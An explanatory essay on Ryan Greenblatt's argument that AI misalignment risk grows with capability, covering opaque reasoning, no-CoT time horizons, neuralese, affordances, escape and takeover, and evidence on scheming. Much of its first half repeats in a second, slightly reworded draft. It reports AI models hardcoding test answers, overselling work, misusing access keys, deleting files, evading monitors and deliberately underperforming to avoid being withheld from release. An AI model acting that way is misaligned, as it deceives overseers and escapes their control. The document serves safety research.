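# Ryan Greenblatt on why misalignment risk grows with AI capability

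## The three reasons given in the post

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users want, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Most people who work on the problem agree that misalignment becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, but that claim can mean several things: a more capable system might be more likely to have bad aims, people might trust it with more, or it might do more damage if it tried. Ryan Greenblatt separated these possibilities in a short post of 11 April 2025, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, because anyone estimating the risk from a particular model needs to know which of them apply to it.

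Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and a board member of Forethought, another research organisation. Redwood introduced the field of "AI control", which studies how to get useful work from AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert the people using them. Greenblatt takes the same outlook in the post, where he describes mechanisms behind the risk and adds some personal guesses about its size. He ran no experiments for the post and doesn't try to show that any existing model is plotting against its developers.

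Misalignment covers a wide range of behaviour, much of it mundane. In *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), an August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt recalled that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write the answers to a program's tests straight into the code, so the tests passed but the program was useless. The post is about a much worse kind, which Greenblatt calls egregious misalignment, where an AI is misaligned enough to deceive its developers strategically and work against them. For example, such an AI might find a hole in a company's security code but report that the code is sound, because the hole may be useful later. An AI is scheming if it hides misaligned aims to gain power later, for instance by behaving well throughout training so that its developers have no reason to change it.

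Greenblatt doesn't treat mundane misalignment as proof of egregious misalignment. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he complained at length that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, but he doubted that this behavior reflected coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage.

### A higher chance of egregious misalignment

Greenblatt first claims that more capable AIs are more likely to become egregiously misaligned without their developers detecting it or training it out. He bases this partly on how well models can reason without showing it.

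Current models do much of their reasoning in writing. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. The model does one step, writes down the result, and reads it back before taking the next. These notes are the model's chain of thought. Opaque reasoning is whatever the model works out internally without putting it into readable text, as when it answers a two-step sum straight away.

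The post links opaque reasoning to misalignment without spelling out the steps, but they are easy to fill in. A schemer has to recognise that it is in training, work out what the developers hope to see, and conclude that supplying it will serve its own aims. If a model can only do this reasoning in writing, it leaves a record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes et al., 2025) recommends checking such records for intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will be missed. Developers who find a suspicious chain of thought can investigate and change the training. If the model can do all of this reasoning without writing it down, they have no such record to check, and training that rewards good behaviour will reward the schemer as much as an honest model, since both behave well.

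How much a model can do in its head depends on its architecture. Most current language models are transformers. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer runs its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A step of reasoning that depends on an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, so the height of the stack limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. To go further, the model must write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a quantity, opaque serial depth: the length of the longest chain of computation that never passes through something people can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) has an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

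depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. For a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. The depth stays the same if the model writes a thousand more tokens of reasoning within the same text length, because each written token is a readable break in the chain.

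Greenblatt's expectation that opaque reasoning grows with capability has held up reasonably well, even where architectures haven't changed. The Redwood researchers found that the depth of open models has barely increased in recent years, and developers have instead gotten extra reasoning by having models write more. But a model can also get more out of the depth it has. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing anything out. The OpenAI researchers expect chains of thought to become a weaker tool for monitoring as models improve, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

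Greenblatt was not certain of this, writing that it "isn't entirely obvious" how opaque and readable reasoning will relate in future systems. If most progress comes from longer and better written reasoning, a model could be extremely capable and still poor at reasoning without writing it out. Egregious misalignment might then become plausible only once AIs were very capable and had wide freedom to act. Greenblatt thinks the risk is substantially lower in such scenarios, so he gives them less attention when he thinks about countermeasures.

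Greenblatt also expects more and more new capability to come from long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that take many steps, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. But a grader can only score what it can observe. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt described how this could go wrong in stages. Some models learn to cheat because cheating scores well. The company finds this annoying, builds detectors and trains against what they catch. The cheats that survive are those the detectors miss, which tend to involve covering up and pretending to have done the work. Later the company discovers some of these older cheats and trains against them too, which rewards concealment that holds up for longer and under closer scrutiny. In this scenario, training makes models more deceptive even though nobody wants that and each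 round of correction is sensible on its own.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he added a second layer of selection. Companies also choose among training methods, and they prefer those that produce models which behave well in actual use. Both training and this choice of methods therefore favour a model that games its training but behaves well in actual use. Schemers fit that description, since gaming training keeps their aims intact and good behaviour elsewhere keeps people from looking closely. Greenblatt says other models fit it too.

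Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, objected that a model under pressure to stop cheating could learn not to cheat, rather than learning to hide it. He pointed out that children punished for stealing biscuits don't usually grow into adults who have been waiting for a chance to steal. Greenblatt answered that children start with social instincts from evolution and go through far less trial and reward than a model does. Patel replied that developers also have far stronger tools than parents for instilling good behaviour, such as running millions of copies of a model through staged temptations and adjusting it directly. Greenblatt largely accepted this. He said it was unclear how the forces would balance, and that he could imagine models being "really aligned" by the time they fully automate AI research. This seems the least settled of his reasons for expecting the chance of misalignment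 to rise. It depends largely on whether graders get better at spotting cheating as quickly as models get better at disguising it, and he expects graders to fall behind wherever the work is hard for people to understand.

Finally, Greenblatt expects future architectures to use "neuralese", meaning that the model passes its reasoning forward as internal numbers with no readable text in between. In the example above, a thousand such steps would increase the depth from 8,600 to 8.6 million, which leaves room for a great deal of planning. Neuralese is also harder to interpret than a chain of thought. A model first learns to use words by imitating human text, so the words in its reasoning start out with roughly their ordinary meanings. Internal numbers don't start out with meanings people know. Training shapes them into whatever is useful to the next step, so a developer can't read a plan from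 them, good or bad.

When Greenblatt wrote the post, this was a forecast. In September 2026 the news outlet The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that runs data through the same layers more than once. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the recurrence but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. That is far less than a thousandfold increase, and Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. But Redwood Research estimates that even doubling the depth through looping would equal years of growth under the usual approach.

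### Wider use and wider permissions

Even if a model's aims stayed the same, it could become more dangerous because people would do more with it. Greenblatt uses "affordances" to mean the access, permissions and freedom to act that people give an AI. A model has few affordances if it drafts code for an engineer to read, and many if it holds the passwords to a company's servers and makes changes overnight that nobody checks until morning.

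When Greenblatt wrote the post, companies mostly kept AIs out of high-stakes work, limited what they could access, and had people check their output wherever mistakes would be serious. They did so mainly because the models weren't good enough to justify heavier use. Concern about misalignment played little part, so Greenblatt doesn't expect the limits to last. As models improve, withholding permissions and requiring human checks sacrifices more productivity, and he thinks companies will end up running powerful AIs autonomously, at massive scale and with substantial access and permissions. His own work reflects this shift. According to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by April 2026 he was often running Anthropic's models fully autonomously for long stretches. He also noted that on difficult tasks AIs sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, or delete files, in order to succeed.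 He had seen only a little of this himself, but it shows that a model may use a key it can reach even when the task doesn't allow it.

A commenter on the post argued that this reason contributes to the previous one. Current models are roughly aligned, in the loose sense that they do what people want with occasional mistakes. The commenter thought models were easier to keep aligned at lower capability because humans can still oversee them fairly well. That oversight matters during training as well as in use. When the people grading a model's work make systematic errors, training teaches the model to exploit those errors. As the work gets harder to judge, graders make more of these errors, and the result is a misaligned AI.

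This seems right to me about training, and it is close to Greenblatt's own later account of reinforcement learning.

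## The three reasons given in the post

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users want. People who work on preventing this mostly agree that misalignment becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, but that claim can mean several things. A more capable system might be more likely to have bad aims, people might trust it with more, or it might do more damage if it tried. Ryan Greenblatt separated these possibilities in a short post of 11 April 2025, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, because anyone estimating the risk from a particular model needs to know which of them apply to it.

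Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and a board member of Forethought, another research organisation. Redwood introduced the field of "AI control", which looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their users. Greenblatt takes the same outlook in the post, where he describes mechanisms behind the risk and gives some personal guesses about its size. He ran no experiments for the post and doesn't try to show that any existing model is plotting against its developers.

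Misalignment covers a wide range of behaviour, much of it mundane. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview, Greenblatt recalled that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write the answers to a program's tests straight into the code, so that the tests passed whether or not the program worked. The post is about a much worse kind, which Greenblatt calls egregious misalignment, where an AI is misaligned enough to deceive its developers strategically and work against them. For example, a model might check a company's security code, find a hole, keep quiet because the hole may be useful later, and report that the code is sound. An AI is scheming if it hides misaligned aims to gain power later, for instance by behaving well throughout training so that its developers have no reason to change it.

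Greenblatt doesn't treat mundane misalignment as proof of egregious misalignment. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he complained at length that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, but he doubted that coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage caused this.

### A higher chance of egregious misalignment

Greenblatt first claims that more capable AIs are more likely to become egregiously misaligned without their developers detecting it or training it out. He bases this partly on how well models can reason without showing it.

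Current models do much of their reasoning in writing. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. The model writes down the result of each step and reads it back before taking the next. These notes are the model's chain of thought. Opaque reasoning is whatever the network works out internally without putting it into readable text, as when a model gives the answer to a two-step sum straight away.

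Greenblatt links opaque reasoning to misalignment without spelling out the steps, but they are easy to infer. A schemer has to recognise that it is in training, work out what the developers hope to see, and conclude that supplying it will serve its own aims. If a model can only do this reasoning in writing, it leaves a record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitors that search such records for intent to misbehave, though it concedes that they will miss some misbehaviour. Developers who find a suspicious chain of thought can investigate and change the training. If the model can do all of this reasoning without writing it down, developers have no such record to search, and training that rewards good behaviour will reward a schemer as much as an honest model, since both behave well.

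How much a model can do in its head depends on its architecture. Most current language models are transformers. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer runs its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A step of reasoning that depends on an earlier step has to happen further up the stack, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. To go further, the model must write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a quantity, opaque serial depth: the length of the longest chain of computation that never passes through something people can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) has an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

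depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width here is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. For a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. If the model uses a thousand of those tokens for written reasoning, the depth is still 8,600, because each written token is a readable break in the chain.

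Greenblatt's expectation that opaque reasoning grows with capability has held up reasonably well, although the Redwood researchers found that the depth of open models has barely increased in recent years. Developers have instead gotten more reasoning by having models write more. But a model can also reason better without added depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing anything out. The OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

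Greenblatt was not certain of this, writing that it "isn't entirely obvious" how opaque and readable reasoning will relate in future systems. If most progress comes from longer and better written reasoning, a model could be extremely capable but still poor at opaque reasoning. Egregious misalignment might then become plausible only once AIs were already very capable and had wide freedom to act. He thinks the risk is substantially lower in such cases, so he gives them less attention when considering countermeasures.

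Another reason concerns the source of new capability, which Greenblatt expects to be increasingly long-horizon reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks that take many steps, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. But a grader can only score what it can detect. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt described how this could go wrong in stages. Some models learn to cheat because cheating scores well. The company finds that this makes them less useful, so it builds detectors and trains against the cheating they catch. The remaining cheating tends to involve covering up and pretending to have done the work. Later the company discovers some of the old cheating and trains against that too, which rewards concealment that holds up for longer and under closer scrutiny. Each round of correction is sensible on its own,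 and nobody involved wants a deceptive model.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* he added that companies choose among training methods and prefer those that produce models that behave well in actual use. Both training and this choice of methods favour a model that games its training but stops doing so with customers. Schemers fit that description, since gaming training keeps their aims intact and good behaviour elsewhere keeps people from looking closely. Greenblatt says they aren't the only models that fit it.

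Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, wasn't convinced. A model under pressure to stop cheating could learn to hide it, but it could also learn not to cheat, and Patel pointed out that punishing children for stealing cookies does not usually produce adults who were only biding their time. Greenblatt answered that children start with social instincts from evolution and go through far less trial and reward than models do. Patel replied that developers also have far stronger tools than parents for instilling good behaviour, since they can run millions of copies of a model through staged temptations and adjust it directly. Greenblatt more or less accepted this. He said it was unclear how the forces would balance, and that he could imagine models being "really aligned" by the time they fully automate AI research. This seems the least settled of his reasons for thinking misalignment becomes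 more likely. It depends largely on whether graders get better at spotting cheating as quickly as models get better at disguising it, and he expects graders to fall behind wherever the work is hard for people to understand.

Greenblatt also expects future architectures to make more use of "neuralese", meaning that the model passes its reasoning forward as internal numbers with no readable text in between. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth of the 100-layer model by a thousand, from 8,600 to 8.6 million, which leaves room for a great deal of planning. A developer who looked at the numbers couldn't read the model's plans in them, good or bad. The words in a chain of thought start out with roughly their ordinary meanings because a model first learns to use words by imitating human text. Internal numbers have no ordinary meanings to start from, and training shapes them into whatever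 is useful to the next step of the computation.

When Greenblatt wrote the post, this was a forecast. In September 2026 the news outlet The Information, relying on an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that runs data through the same layers more than once. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the recurrence but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. That is far short of a thousandfold, and it suggests that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. But Redwood Research estimates that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth under the usual approach.

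### Wider use and wider permissions

A model could become more dangerous even if its aims stayed the same, because people would do more with it. Greenblatt uses "affordances" to mean the access, permissions and freedom to act that people give an AI. A model that drafts code for an engineer to read has far fewer affordances than one that holds the passwords to a company's servers and makes changes overnight, with nobody looking until morning.

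When Greenblatt wrote the post, companies mostly kept AIs out of high-stakes work, limited their access, and had people check their output, especially where mistakes would be serious. They did this mainly because the models weren't good enough for heavier use to make sense. Concern about misalignment played little part, so Greenblatt doesn't expect the limits to last. As models improve, restricting their permissions and having people check their work will sacrifice more productivity, and he thinks companies will probably end up running powerful AIs autonomously at massive scale, with substantial access and permissions. His own use moved in that direction. By April 2026, according to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he was often running Anthropic's models fully autonomously for long stretches. He also noted that AIs will sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, or delete files,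 to succeed at difficult tasks. He had seen only a little of this himself, but it illustrates the risk of giving AIs access they don't need.

One commenter on *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argued that these changes also make misalignment itself more likely. Current models are roughly aligned, meaning that they do what people want with occasional mistakes. The commenter thought this was easier to achieve at lower capability, where humans can still oversee an AI fairly well in both training and use. Systematic flaws in human oversight during training produce a misaligned AI, because training then rewards whatever gets past the overseers. These flaws grow as the work gets harder to judge.

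The point looks right, and it is close to the account of reinforcement learning that Greenblatt later gave. The damage comes from training on work that people can't check, which can happen even if the company never releases the model. But wide use can make training worse too. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt imagined AIs that run much of a company's AI development, do well at whatever is easy to verify, and are careless about the subtler work of making the next model safe. In his scenario, their successors are more misaligned and better at covering up problems. He called this outcome a "sloppocalypse". Restricting only what finished models may do doesn't protect a company against this, because the problem starts while the models are being built.

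### Greater ability to cause harm

Greenblatt's remaining reason is that gaining power and undermining human control are difficult, and more capable AIs are better at difficult things. This seems to overlap with his point about wider affordances, and a commenter asked how the two differ, since an AI with more affordances has more power. Greenblatt answered that humans intentionally give an AI its affordances, whereas he meant power that the AI gains in a way its creators don't want, probably by subversion.

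The reader replied with an example from corporate life. A chief executive delegates some powers to a middle manager on purpose, and is often glad when the manager takes on more without asking. Another manager plays office politics until the executive feels forced to hand over powers, and does so intentionally but unwillingly. Greenblatt allowed that there might be a spectrum, but thought that some cases were clear-cut and the distinction was still useful. The reader denied that a single scale could capture the differences, because it matters how much agency the human and the AI each have and whether the AI cooperates. For example, a passive executive can gradually lose a company to a brilliant manager who cooperates at every step.

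The distinction is useful for Greenblatt's purpose because the remedies differ. A company can decide to cut back affordances, but it needs security and monitoring to guard against power that an AI takes for itself. Still, the reader found a real gap. People could hand over control bit by bit to AIs that never deceive anyone, and a company watching only for subversion would miss it. The post is about AIs that work against their developers and doesn't cover that case.

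Greenblatt divides the ability to do harm into stages. An AI can start doing harm without escaping. For example, a company might ask a model to do safety research or maintain its computer security, and the model might deliberately do the job slightly wrong. This takes skill because the errors have to look like honest mistakes over a long run of work.

A more capable model also has a better chance of escaping the company's control, for example through what Greenblatt calls a rogue deployment, in which copies of the model run without the company's oversight. Control techniques raise the level of capability needed to escape, so the same model might escape from one company but not another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists several such precautions, among them stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does, including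 its chain of thought.

Takeover is the stage after escape, in which AIs gain hard power over the world against the wishes of humans. Greenblatt argues that this would take a very capable AI however badly the company behaved. A reckless company can make escape much easier by removing its own safeguards, but an escaped AI would still have to out-compete the rest of humanity, including people with strong reasons to fight back once they noticed.

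### Better aligned and still riskier

Greenblatt gives no formula, but one can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that a model is egregiously misaligned, the chance that its position gives it an opening, and the chance that it then succeeds. If, to use invented figures, these chances are 10%, 5% and 2% for an older model, the product is 0.01%. Its successor might have half the chance of misalignment, 5%, but be more skilled and do more sensitive work, which raises the other figures to 20% and 10%. The product is then 0.1%, so the newer model is ten times as risky even though it is less likely to be misaligned.

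In GPT-6 Astra, such indicators moved in different directions. OpenAI called it better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But it was also OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was also harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and put less incriminating information there, and when OpenAI's testers told it to evade their monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, so it shows that Astra can hide but is weak evidence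 of whether it is inclined to. Even so, knowing only that Astra was better aligned would have told someone rather little about how safe it was to run.

Where flags depend on what a monitor can read, a model that reveals less may draw fewer flags without behaving any better. Greenblatt has a similar worry about alignment tests in general, because he suspects that models recognise most of them as tests. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel asked how anyone could falsify a theory in which better results are a bad sign. Greenblatt replied that improving scores are evidence of better alignment, and that he would be more worried if scores were getting worse. He would put more weight on how models behave on tasks at the limit of their abilities, because he expects people to be using them for such tasks when AI research becomes automated.

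Greenblatt expects misalignment risk to rise rapidly around the point when AIs can replace large fractions of human cognitive labour, since several causes increase it together. He also thinks egregious misalignment will probably become plausible well before most of the danger arrives, because a model can acquire bad aims long before it has the access and skill to act on them. He is less confident of that order if chains of thought stay readable.

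## Experiments on hidden reasoning and scheming

Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become more likely partly because more capable models can plan more without writing anything down. Researchers have since measured that ability, and it has grown faster than they forecast. Finding out whether models use it to scheme is much harder, and the evidence is mixed.

### How much models can do without writing

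In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer easy maths problems immediately, with no chain of thought (CoT). He converted the scores into a no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time without writing out any reasoning. The method came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which had used it on tasks where models could write at any length. Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading Anthropic model, had a no-CoT time horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

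The weak point was the human times, which were estimated rather than measured. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school maths competition, and judged its answers roughly reasonable. If every estimate were double the true time, the horizon would be doubled too, but its growth rate from one model to the next would look the same. If Opus 4.5 overestimated the times only for the hard problems, the growth would look too fast.

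In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors including Greenblatt extended the work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-relevant reasoning. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered. The researchers had records of how long people took on some questions and ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for the rest, this time with examples of real human times.

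For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, which has success falling smoothly as questions get longer. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the question, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and T is the horizon. When t equals T, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If T is 3 minutes and b is, for illustration, 1, the model gets 80% of 45-second questions right and 20% of 12-minute ones. To see how much the result depended on the mix of tasks, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs.

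GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when the researchers dropped any single model, added longer tasks, or kept only the questions with measured human times. With only those human-timed questions, though, the interval widened to 166 to 1,883 days, so they aren't enough on their own to establish how fast the horizon is growing.

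Ward and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on human times. They gave each question to o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing, and recorded the fewest tokens it needed to get the answer right in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can do without written reasoning what takes o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the figure doubles every 437 days. The best reason to believe the trend is that the two measures roughly agree. Neither cleanly separates reasoning from memory, since some of the questions test recall.

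Models have improved about twice as fast when they can write out their reasoning. METR found that their time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days, while the no-CoT horizon doubles about once a year. The two grew at similar rates until GPT-4, in 2023. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text, and less from doing more in a single pass through the network.

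This is better news than Greenblatt's post might suggest. If both trends held, the ratio between what a model can do with writing and without it would double about once a year, and the most demanding work would depend more and more on text that people can read. I wouldn't rely too heavily on the comparison, because the tasks differ and the interval for the no-CoT trend includes 182 days. A schemer also needs only enough hidden reasoning to form a plan, so the absolute length of the no-CoT horizon matters more than its share of the full horizon.

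Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt that it is enough for long-term planning to gain power, such as deciding to behave well in training for strategic reasons. Their trend implies about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, and they think the 2030 figure would allow much more subversion.

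Ward and colleagues describe these figures as a lower bound. Models trained to reason at length may do badly when forced to answer at once, so better prompting could raise the scores. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, which the tests don't count. The figures measure only ability, and the researchers don't claim that any current model hides its reasoning. They note that some models write their reasoning out even when they don't need to.

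The forecast held for about three months. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team tested OpenAI's September 2026 model on the same tasks and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, using only maths problems, estimated 30 minutes. Astra improved most on tasks where each step depends on the result of the one before, such as grid puzzles and chains of look-ups, and planning has the same structure.

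The range is wide because Astra gets nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. Finding the length at which a model fails half the time requires questions it fails, and the set has few long questions. Excluding the benchmarks where scores no longer vary lowers the estimate to 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this leaves out the tasks Astra does best. Even 9.2 minutes exceeds the team's forecast for 2028.

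### Depth and neuralese

A practical drawback of time horizons is that no one can measure them until the model exists. A company can calculate opaque serial depth from a design before training starts, by counting sequential computational steps. A computer can add a thousand numbers in about ten steps by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, which is why the formula for depth contains logarithms.

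Redwood Research calculates that Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a depth of 1,954 steps. Of its 26 layers, 22 use only nearby text and add 73 steps each, while the other four use the whole text and add 79 each. Choosing the next token adds another 32. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000.

The result depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left room for several definitions, and Redwood chose a permissive one. It requires that the model learned to produce the text by imitating things people can understand, and that later training doesn't add new symbols without human meanings or turn words into a code for some other kind of data. Reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. This definition keeps the measure simple enough to apply in advance, but a model with low depth could still have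 a chain of thought nobody can follow.

The measure can also give too high a score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets 12,200 steps of its depth from a routine that repeatedly rebalances sets of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters and couldn't plan anything. Redwood attributes the resulting score to a flaw in its own definition of depth.

Redwood estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers rises with roughly the eighth root of the computing power used in training. That power has been growing fivefold a year, a rate at which depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. The no-CoT horizon has been doubling about once a year, but a small increase in depth may lengthen it considerably. Experiments by Ward and colleagues on open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the horizon, though the researchers weren't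 confident of the exact figure. If it is right, growth in depth would double the horizon in about 16 months, and so could account for much of the trend. Better text prediction seems to contribute too. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence for the link that OpenAI had found between predicting text well and answering well without written reasoning.

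Neuralese would end this slow growth, but as far as outsiders can tell, no frontier model uses it on a large scale. Redwood doesn't know how deep closed models are but would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. A model that took a thousand steps in neuralese would exceed that depth many times over. Some smaller models do pass reasoning forward as internal numbers. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for example, refines a whole passage of text over several rounds and carries unreadable numbers from each round to the next. Its developers say they can often work out what those numbers encode, but Redwood expects this to get harder as models grow.

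GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, is the closest a frontier model has come. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited how far the technique went. Redwood points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were and still fit Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4. At the usual rate, an increase of that size would take three to six years.

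Pachocki's reassurance is incomplete because he didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole text. In some looped designs, results from late loops can feed into the early layers when the model processes later tokens, so the depth could build up as the text gets longer. A company can also raise the number of loops without designing a new model. Some small research models have worked well with more loops than they usually had in training, while others became unreliable. Nobody outside the companies knows which pattern holds for frontier models.

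### Why capable models might not scheme

A model that can plan unseen may not be inclined to. Some of the most useful evidence about this inclination comes from models that reason at length in readable text, because they can do all the reasoning that scheming requires and the text would record it.

The 2025 essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* starts from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released that year. R1 has extensive information about how companies train AI, can reason towards a goal over many steps, and sometimes cheats in training. In 2022, the essayist would have thought such a model had a real chance of scheming. Yet R1's written reasoning in ordinary training shows no trace of scheming. The same is true of R1-Zero, a version whose developers put no pressure on its reasoning to look harmless, so concealment is a less natural explanation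 for this absence.

One traditional explanation for why a model might not scheme is that scheming wastes effort. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, argued that training might favour models that start the task directly over models that first work out why they should pretend to cooperate. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for R1, because a few lines of plotting add very little to thousands of words of reasoning, and training is too imprecise to remove them. He estimates a 75% chance that if someone started R1-Zero off with a short passage of scheming, further training of the same kind would leave it there.

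The essayist instead considers where the model's habits come from. R1 learned nearly everything it knows by predicting text, mostly written by people. Reinforcement learning added little by comparison, since a few megabytes of sample reasoning are enough to turn the original text predictor, with its terabytes of weights, into something like R1. Human writing contains few people who try very hard at maths problems while secretly plotting against whoever set them, so the model has little such behaviour to imitate. The same network also produces both the short, polite answers that users see and the long reasoning behind them, which makes it more likely that the two share a personality.

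Reinforcement learning could still override all this if it rewarded scheming strongly enough, but the essayist thinks it mostly hasn't. R1 probably reached full effort within the first ten of roughly ten thousand training steps and spent the rest learning particular ways to solve problems. Its typical cheat was to guess when it couldn't solve the problem, which doesn't require any understanding of what its developers want.

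These considerations lowered the essayist's estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate applies to the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold and accounts for whatever precautions companies take. The essayist calls a 15% chance high and doesn't extend the argument to systems far beyond human ability.

The sharpest reply came from a researcher who had worked on a 2025 study of training models not to scheme, and who said the description was plainly wrong for OpenAI's models. In many environments, one experimental version from late in capabilities training reasoned openly and at great length about what the grader would reward. Its awareness of its own situation had risen sharply during that training, and its reasoning had become harder to read.

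The essayist agreed that the claim needed the qualifier "in regular training environments". But the essayist replied that most of the examples came from environments that nudged the model towards breaking rules, while real schemers should scheme without a nudge. The researcher also cited a case in which nobody had given the model a goal. The model came across a document saying that a high score would stop its release, and deliberately did worse. The essayist counted results like this among the strongest evidence for scheming so far, but not enough to change the estimate much.

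The researcher and Greenblatt have similar views on the cause of scheming. The researcher thinks R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals, and that it has none because companies haven't yet done much training on long tasks. Many people are working to change that. Greenblatt's post also emphasizes this kind of training. R1 is therefore good evidence that reasoning skill alone doesn't produce scheming, but much weaker evidence about models trained mostly on week-long projects.

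Readable text also matters to the argument, because human writing can keep a model's reasoning human-like only if the reasoning stays close to human writing. The essayist thought some of the reassurance would remain if models stopped reasoning in readable text, because short and long reasoning would still share a network, but did not expect that change soon. Similarly, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt thought current designs made scheming less likely. He thought neuralese would reverse this, as would opaque memory, in which a model stores internal numbers and reads them back in later work. On his account, part of the increase in risk would come from an architecture that a company could choose not to use.

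### Comparisons between models

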